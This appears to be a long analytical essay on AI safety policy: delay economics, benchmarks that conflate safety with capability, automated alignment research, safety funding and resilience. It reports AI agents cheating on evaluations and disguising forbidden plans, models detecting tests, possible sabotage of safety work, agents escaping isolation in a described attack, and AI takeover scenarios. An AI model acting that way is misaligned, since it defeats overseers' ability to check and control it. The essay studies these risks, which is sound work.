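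The result also depends on the danger lasting as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology, as the danger of nuclear war does. But much of the danger from superintelligence comes from the step of building it. If that step carries a 10% risk no matter when people take it, going faster only brings the risk forward. If the risk is higher when they hurry, going faster makes things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss such risks and find that speed has an ambiguous effect on them.

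Both sorts of danger fit into the break-even formula. For someone who counts future people, the main drawback of a delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, so m becomes the part of the yearly extinction risk from other causes that safe AI would remove. If that were 0.1% a year, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 0.18 percentage points. This is about an eighth of 1.4, but about 900,000 times the 0.0000002 points needed to make up for lost time alone.

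Whether a two-year delay would achieve this depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk. If it lowers a 10% risk by a tenth of its current level each year, two years cut the risk by 1.9 percentage points. That is enough to justify the delay even if only living people count and AI would have prevented every death. If it lowers the risk by a hundredth of its current level each year, two years cut it by only 0.2 points. The delay is then a clear mistake under those same assumptions, but barely worthwhile for someone who counts future people and accepts the 0.1%. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth. The rate would depend on how people used the two years, and a halt that kept safety researchers away from the most capable models might not achieve even the lower rate.

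## Putting safety research ahead of capability research

The faster safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, the more valuable a delay is. Research prioritisation aims to speed up that research without delaying anything. The idea of prioritising research this way predates today's AI models and applies to much more than AI.

### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying the development of biological weapons.

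In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive. He conjectured that as long as research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is technically possible. If so, opposing a technology cannot prevent it permanently, but it can change when the technology arrives and what protections exist by then.

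Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for funders and regulators in 2022. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it does, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. For AI, these could be, respectively, a training method that makes a model refuse to help with weapons, software that repairs security holes before an AI-assisted attacker finds them, and a specialised tool in place of a general agent. Their main precedent is clean energy, which governments promoted as a substitute for fossil fuels. The principle works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

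In his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis argued for funding safe AI instead of restricting it. He thought a ban would fail because rival countries would have strong military reasons to break it and nobody could check whether they had. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose projects that both advanced AI and built in safeguards. He intended the grants to raise capability, which made sense if the funded projects were likely to produce the most advanced systems. A public grant could perhaps have achieved this in 2010, but today it would have to compete with companies that, by an estimate Chan and colleagues cite, are investing a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

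Most supporters now want to fund safety research on systems that other people are building. This approach depends on four premises:

- researchers can improve safety without improving capability just as much;
- they can do enough of the work before the dangerous systems exist;
- more money, staff and computing power produce more safety;
- safety research can stay ahead once AI systems do most of the research on both sides.

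### Methods that serve both purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known counterexample to the claim that safety can be separated from capability. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, developed it in 2017 for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company used the same method to build ChatGPT. The method made models more polite and less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made them much more useful, and it helped start the commercial race.

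A safety method can also speed up AI development without making a model cleverer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a system nobody can control is of little use for automated research, so alignment problems (failures to make AI systems do what people intend) may hold capabilities back. A company that solved them could hand more of its research to AI and make an intelligence explosion happen sooner. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may make catastrophic misuse more likely, and asks researchers to include a short assessment of this danger in their papers.

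Research prioritisation can still work despite these side effects, because it only needs to help safety more than capability. Suppose again that a dangerous system is four years away and the methods for controlling it are six years away. A discovery that saves safety researchers three years and capability researchers six months is worth having, because the control methods then arrive after three years and the system after three and a half. If the same discovery saved capability researchers eighteen months, the system would still arrive first.

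*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds this leakage into a mathematical model of a safety fund. The fund can tolerate more leakage if the dangerous system is far off, and less if a lot of safety work remains. It would therefore pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capability is below a set limit. But the fund has to choose projects before they produce the results needed to measure that correlation.

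### What safety benchmarks measure

The correlation in that proposal comes from *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They call it "safetywashing" to present improvements in capability as progress in safety, and they studied how easily common safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) allow this.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means no overall relationship,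 and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. If a safety benchmark ranked five models in order of capability, except that the top two swapped places with each other and so did the bottom two, the correlation would be 80%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, as a stand-in for work that people struggle to check | 88.8% |
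| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
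| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 80% is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

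Their results for calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, show how this can happen. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence. Only A is perfectly calibrated, but B has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.24, where lower is better) because the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

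A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. The correlation may mean that the problem will shrink as models improve, in which case safety researchers should work on something else, as Ren and colleagues recommend. But a correlation across different models doesn't show whether a particular method makes a given model safer. The Brier score can be a reasonable way to compare two training methods on one model if both leave its accuracy unchanged. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety.

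Later work has found both patterns again. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a preprint by five independent researchers, examined benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). In one benchmark, models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were safe. The main score had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, but the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 16%. The main score was also a poor measure because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

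Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Two safety scores seemed to conflict when they tested seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. The link between greater capability and more blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios also weakened as they added models, from −44% with 21 models to −16% with 40. The figures in *Safetywashing* come from 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for today's models.

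The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *Safetywashing* warned in 2024 that companies were reporting a version of BBQ that mostly measures capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues wrote that the accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

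Researchers can separate some safety work from capability work, but they can't rely on whether it is labelled safety research. Extra money seems best spent on problems that get worse as models become more capable, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, because ordinary progress in capabilities won't solve them. Ren and colleagues describe how researchers can present capability work as safety work to win grants. A large new safety fund would increase the temptation to do this, so it would need people who can tell the two apart.

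### Working early, and getting more for more money

Safety researchers can already study weaker versions of many problems, although it is uncertain how well their results will carry over to later systems. They cannot study a failure that has not appeared yet, or one so rare in current models that nobody has built a test for it. They also need time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long. A race can therefore harm safety research even if funding for that research stays the same.

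Additional resources may also produce less progress in safety than in capability. A capability researcher needs only one proof to show that a model can prove a theorem, while a safety researcher has to show that a model cannot be made to do something harmful, even by people trying hard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws this contrast and concludes that when a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative.

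Showing that a model misbehaves only very rarely takes a large number of tests. If a model behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a researcher can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one case in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than one case in a million takes about 3 million tests with no misbehavior. Even at that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could misbehave up to 100 times a day. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but some models can often detect that they are being tested.

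Money helps safety research by paying for more tests, but it helps less if researchers don't know what to test for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure.

### Anthropic's automated safety researchers

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that safety research can stay ahead of capability research during an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by people. If this continues, a few thousand extra human researchers will make little difference to whether safety research keeps its lead. That will depend on how well AI does safety research and how much computing power companies allocate to that research.

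Anthropic has tried to find out how well AI does it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an experiment in which its Claude models looked for ways to supervise strong AI models with weaker ones. A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude ten failures to reduce:

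- sycophancy;
- giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards);
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or other data;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task;
- hiding uncertainty.

They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them, so the agents could quickly test ideas. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the method was used to train a small AI model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate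 program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raises a model's benchmark score from 40% to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or three quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one to get any credit. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

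According to Anthropic, the best method for each of the ten failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods changed the models' behaviour while leaving their measured capabilities about the same, which is good evidence that safety can be separated from capability. However, the check on capabilities covered only three and would not have rejected a method that raised them.

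For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people to propose methods and gave each of them up to eight hours. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, Claude found a method that beat the best human idea, in 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results, while each human idea was tested only once. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Perhaps one round of corrections would have made some of those ideas work.

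Picking the best of 150 results also favours the agents, because some scores are high by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random errors typically moved each score by three points, the luckiest method would score about eight points above its true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

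Anthropic's announcement reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' methods. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude than the average did, since Claude's best method was only 20% better.

The agents also depended on human work. 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that started from one of the new human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but both groups had read the same research literature.

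Even so, an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours, although this excludes the cost of the chips that train and test the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

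In a test closer to what would happen in an intelligence explosion, they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The result suggests that a weaker model can help make a stronger one safe, but the two were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. The test also covered only the ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training for other tasks.

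### Can people trust the results?

An AI system that does safety research may itself be unsafe and could sabotage the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found a mild form of misconduct, with cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

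But the 39 cases are only those the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the checker may share the researcher's blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not reveal them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The plan needs a first system that has no hidden aims. It also needs people to recognise good safety research, which they may not be able to do even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Capability researchers can measure whether a new model writes better code, but safety researchers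 cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge how strong the indirect evidence is.

Training AI systems to do research could make their mistakes harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

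Many studies could also be wrong for the same reason. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten assume that the model being tested behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the chance that they all miss the fault is at least 5%. Copies of one AI model have the same training and could easily share such an assumption. Producing a thousand more studies with those copies would make the evidence look stronger without reducing that 5%.

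The August experiment avoided most of these difficulties because it used benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. This makes its success believable, but it also means the experiment didn't test the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also expect that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. In their experiment, five agents tried about 150 methods in 48 hours or less. If each test had taken two days, the same agents could have tried only five.

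Chan and colleagues still consider reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems unsolved. Automated research can probably speed up safety work on failures people already know how to measure. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect safety work on hidden aims, or on failures nobody has thought of, to keep up with capability research.

### How much safety research gets

Nobody knows exactly how much the world spends on AI safety research, because it is hard to define and much of it happens inside companies that don't publish a separate figure for it. The available figures all suggest that it gets a small share of AI research spending.

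In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Surveys of AI researchers also show wide support for giving safety more priority, though not for any particular share of research budgets.

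Stephen McAleese counted the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical research and the rest worked on subjects such as policy. His count depends on which organisations and company teams he included, and a broader definition of safety would raise it.

OpenAI made the clearest company pledge on computing power. In July 2023 it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on a new "superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%. The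 pledge was voluntary, did not state how much the team would get each year, and gave outsiders no way to check it.

Outside the companies, the main sources of money include:

- Open Philanthropy, a large American donor now called Coefficient Giving, which in early 2025 invited proposals for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research;
- the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million in February 2026 with help from OpenAI, Microsoft and others;
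- the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023 with just over $10 million.

Together these three funds total less than $100 million, spread over more than one year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. The three funds come to less than 2% of that. AI companies' own safety teams may well spend more than the three funds combined, and some of OpenAI's $5 billion will have gone to safety.

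In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and what it calls "AI resilience". The foundation set no date for spending all of it, and resilience covers much more than research on making models safe. But if even a tenth of the money went to safety research, that would be more than 25 times as much as the three funds combined.

Governments could also use methods other than grants, such as the tax incentives, allocations of computing power, prizes and advance market commitments that Chan and colleagues suggest. Prizes and market commitments pay only for results, so the public doesn't fund work that fails, but they need a reliable measure of success. A prize for the best score on a benchmark that tracks capability would reward whoever trained the largest model. A tax break would tempt companies to relabel their capability research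 as safety research, as would an exemption from a cap on computing power. Allocations of computing power are easier to check if inspectors can see which teams use the chips, but inspectors would still have to judge what those teams are working on.

### What a doubling would change

Suppose that safety research now gets 2% of all AI research spending and that funders double this to 4%. A dangerous system is again four years away, and the methods for controlling it are six years away at the current rate. The result depends on how much faster the work goes with twice the money:

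| What the extra money does | Years until control methods | Compared with the dangerous system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles the speed of safety research | 3.0 | A year early |
| Speeds it up by 41%, because new researchers partly duplicate each other's work | 4.2 | Three months late |
| Does the same, but two of the six years are long experiments that money cannot shorten | 4.8 | Ten months late |

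In the two less favourable cases, doubling the safety budget would not eliminate the dangerous period, but would shorten it from two years to ten months or less. Capability research's share would fall only from 98% to 96%.

Raising the share to a third, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would give safety research almost 17 times as much money. Even under the least favourable assumptions in the table, the control methods would arrive after about three years. If total spending stayed the same, capability research would lose almost a third of its budget. With the same diminishing returns, the dangerous system would then arrive after nearly five years instead of four. A large enough shift of resources would therefore also slow AI down, and companies would probably resist it for that reason.

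Automation could still undo the gain. In the most favourable row, doubling the budget gives safety research a one-year lead. After one year, two years of safety work and three years of capability work remain. Suppose AI systems then take over the research, making capability research ten times as fast but safety research only five times as fast, because its results are harder to check. The remaining capability work takes about 16 weeks and the safety work about 21, so the dangerous system arrives five weeks before the means of controlling it. To finish first, safety research would have to become at least 6.7 times as fast.

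A company could try to close that gap by moving chips from automated capability research to automated safety research when the acceleration begins, but it would have to do so just when those chips became most valuable for building the next model. OpenAI's promise of 20% failed under much weaker pressure, so such a commitment would probably need a fixed yearly amount, outside inspection and a penalty for breaking it.

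## Preparing institutions and limiting how AI is used

Even if safety research succeeded, an intelligence explosion could bring new weapons and new ways of seizing power faster than governments could deal with them. One response is to prepare institutions for rapid change. Another is to limit what AI systems may do, however capable they are. Both can be combined with slowing AI down, though some supporters prefer them to a slowdown.

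### Grand challenges

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Because human thinking would not speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

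They expect such a decade to bring a series of "grand challenges". A development counts as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate, painless extinction and the best that a perfectly cooperative civilisation could achieve. Nobody can measure this, so the threshold is really a way of saying that the stakes must be enormous. Their list includes:

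- AI systems taking control from people;
- biological weapons and swarms of armed drones (one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar);
- a small group seizing a country with an automated army;
- regimes that use loyal AI systems to make themselves permanent;
- the rights of AI systems, if they turn out to have experiences;
- the ownership of resources in space.

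One could argue that only the risk of losing control of superintelligence needs attention now. If people lose control, the other problems won't matter, and if they keep it, they can ask superintelligence to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They would prepare now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, if a chance to solve it will disappear before then, or if early work could change when AI helps, how well it helps, or whom it helps. They think other problems can wait.

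The search for new drugs can mostly wait. Suppose researchers find 10 promising drug candidates a year, and in three years AI will start finding 1,000 a year. Doubling the human effort until then would add 30 candidates, which the AI would find in 11 days. The extra effort would help patients who need a drug before the AI arrives, but would make almost no difference afterwards.

An agreement to share power has to be signed before any country wins the race to build superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise that whoever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning. It values controlling all the world's resources at 100 and a guaranteed fifth of them at 60, because the first fifth already makes its people rich and safe. The race is worth 20 to it and the guarantee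 is worth 60. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning, so the race is worth 80 to it, but a guaranteed four fifths might be worth 95. Both gain by signing before the race is decided. Once the rival has won, it has 100 and would lose by signing. A later AI system could not reopen the bargain, because the winner would control it.

The winner would also have a reason to break an agreement it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could eventually enforce treaties, for example if countries built the terms into their automated armies, but this might come too late. Their test can therefore show that a problem is urgent when nobody yet has a workable solution. It also requires predicting the order in which dangers and remedies will arrive, which may be quite difficult during an intelligence explosion.

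### Faster governments and stronger checks

To help governments respond faster, Chan and colleagues suggest finding safe ways to use AI in policy work and keeping emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI systems. AI advice alone would not be enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the regulators may have waited because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice of the meeting. An AI system might analyse the trial data in an hour, but only a change in the rules would shorten the notice period.

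A government that acts faster can also abuse its power faster. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a check that an automated army might remove. Chan and colleagues therefore propose requiring government AI systems to follow the law, publishing key information about how they are meant to behave, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI systems good enough to help them detect and contest unlawful uses.

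LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the executive branch should need Congress's approval before it uses AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress could examine a particular system even though it can't foresee every design choice and write a rule for it. Requiring approval would slow the government's use of AI, which conflicts with the aim of responding faster. Congress could reduce this conflict by examining systems meant for emergencies in advance.

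Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical defences against biological attacks that terrorists and other groups could design with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add stocks of protective equipment, ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, and systems to detect new diseases.

Many of these preparations take years, because legislators must agree on laws, agencies must hire and train staff, and manufacturers must produce and install equipment. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so those in charge during an explosion may have taken office well before it. They may have little time to study once it starts, so they will rely on what they learned earlier. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will inevitably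 oversee it to some degree. It argues for building the capacity to govern AI under this uncertainty.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will have much longer to adapt. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They argue that even if AI methods are invented quickly, building products with them and getting people to use those products well can be slow.

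Safety is one reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help with early warning. Learning from experience is also slower when mistakes hurt people. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers had to make each round of driving safe before expanding it.

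People also need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little to raise productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The 2024 figures are old, but the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, agreed in 2026 that the economic data so far fit their account.

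They think a gradual increase in automated AI research is more likely than a sudden intelligence explosion. They also say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved explosively, because benefits and dangers come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. This second claim is the weakest part of their case, because AI companies can use a new system for their own research at once, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Chan and colleagues describe how the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were taking an internal test, so slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face.

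Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about control because they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict, for instance, that it won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They would rely on audits, automatic shut-offs and narrow permissions. They also expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. That would catch an unreliable system, but one that can detect tests might pass every stage. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly with AI's help.

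### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

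Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. As training becomes cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive powers to restrict it. If only a few companies supplied AI, one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. They also have a moral objection: a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

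Many of the measures they recommend would help whether or not an intelligence explosion comes, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and disclosure requirements for developers. But they also favour open-weight models and competition between developers, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

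In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer Thompson's argument that AI is dangerous enough to justify exceptional restrictions. They say that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since attackers don't have to reform an organisation before using AI. They hope defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for security flaws have worked on a superhuman scale for years and are freely available, yet they have become mainly defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early days of the internet.

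They estimate that restrictions can keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available for a few months at most. That delay could still be useful, and they accept that testing models before release might give defenders time to prepare. They argue that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by executive order. This explanation weakens their proposal, which depends on governments becoming good at something they have mostly failed to do.

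*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. It adds that the policy conclusions it responds to may be right for the opposite reason, since slowing defenders while attackers speed up would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

### Limiting actions and secrets

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion. His November 2026 paper, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes three ways an AI system can affect the world. To discover something new and use it, the system needs intelligence, knowledge and control (the ability to take the necessary actions). To follow a known recipe, it needs only knowledge and control. With enough control,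 it can do great damage without understanding much. Restricting control therefore blocks all three, while limiting intelligence blocks only the first.

Luuk simulated a searcher that tests ideas, most of which are usually useless. He defined intelligence as the probability that the searcher picks the best available idea instead of a random one, and assumed that intelligence does not shorten tests. A searcher that picks the best idea 90% of the time can then be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. Even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time with slow tests, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 with fast ones, as in software.

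Mandatory approvals for some steps reduced the more intelligent searcher's advantage in software from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if one searcher needs 86 days and the other 10, approvals that add 32 days to each raise the totals to 118 and 42 days. The faster searcher is delayed but still finishes, so the approvals protect people only if somebody uses the extra 32 days to notice the danger and stop it.

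The limit of nine follows from the model's assumptions, which exclude the possibility that a more intelligent scientist might design a quicker experiment, or one that settles ten questions at once. Luuk says the model does not represent real AI systems and leaves out competition and discoveries made by reasoning alone. He also accepts that slow experiments offer much less protection in purely digital work. This is a serious exception because most AI research is digital.

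His answer is to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring physical keys or several people's approval for dangerous actions. Even a system that became superintelligent within a week would have to get past these barriers. He acknowledges that companies have a commercial reason to remove such delays, and that control would be futile if a superintelligent system could get around every barrier. The Hugging Face attack is a warning that barriers can fail, because agents that were supposed to be isolated still obtained internet access.

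Luuk rejects limits on intelligence for two reasons. In a fast explosion, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, and in a slow one, restrictions on control and knowledge would have time to work. He overlooks limits that governments set in advance, such as a rule against training the next model, which doesn't require anyone to weaken a running system. In his own simulation, less intelligent searchers made slower progress in every scenario.

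### If the change takes months

Suppose a government begins a three-year programme to secure hospital computers on the day AI research becomes fully automated. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality doubles at an increasing pace, and the programme would finish 19 months after the ninth doubling. If the doublings kept to their starting pace, the programme would finish four months before the ninth.

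Resilience can still work if the defences are already in place. A stock of masks, or a rule that two people must approve a power station's shutdown, is as useful in a fast crisis as in a slow one. AI can also speed up some defences, especially in software, where it can find a flaw and write the repair. But resilience also depends on learning from failures, and if capabilities doubled every two weeks, a second, worse shock could arrive before anyone had finished investigating the first.

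Resilience is therefore not enough for a change that takes months, unless most of the work is finished beforehand and people can survive the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of staying ready to change course is also limited, because a government can withdraw a subsidy or tighten a rule when the evidence changes, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

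## Whether it is too early to govern

Preparing for an intelligence explosion means acting before it is clear that one is coming. Many scientists, lawyers and politicians object that this is too early, for different reasons. Some think nobody has shown that the danger is real. Some accept the danger but think nobody yet knows which rules would reduce it. Others fear that early rules would protect today's largest companies or lock in a bad standard for decades.

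### Is the danger unproven?

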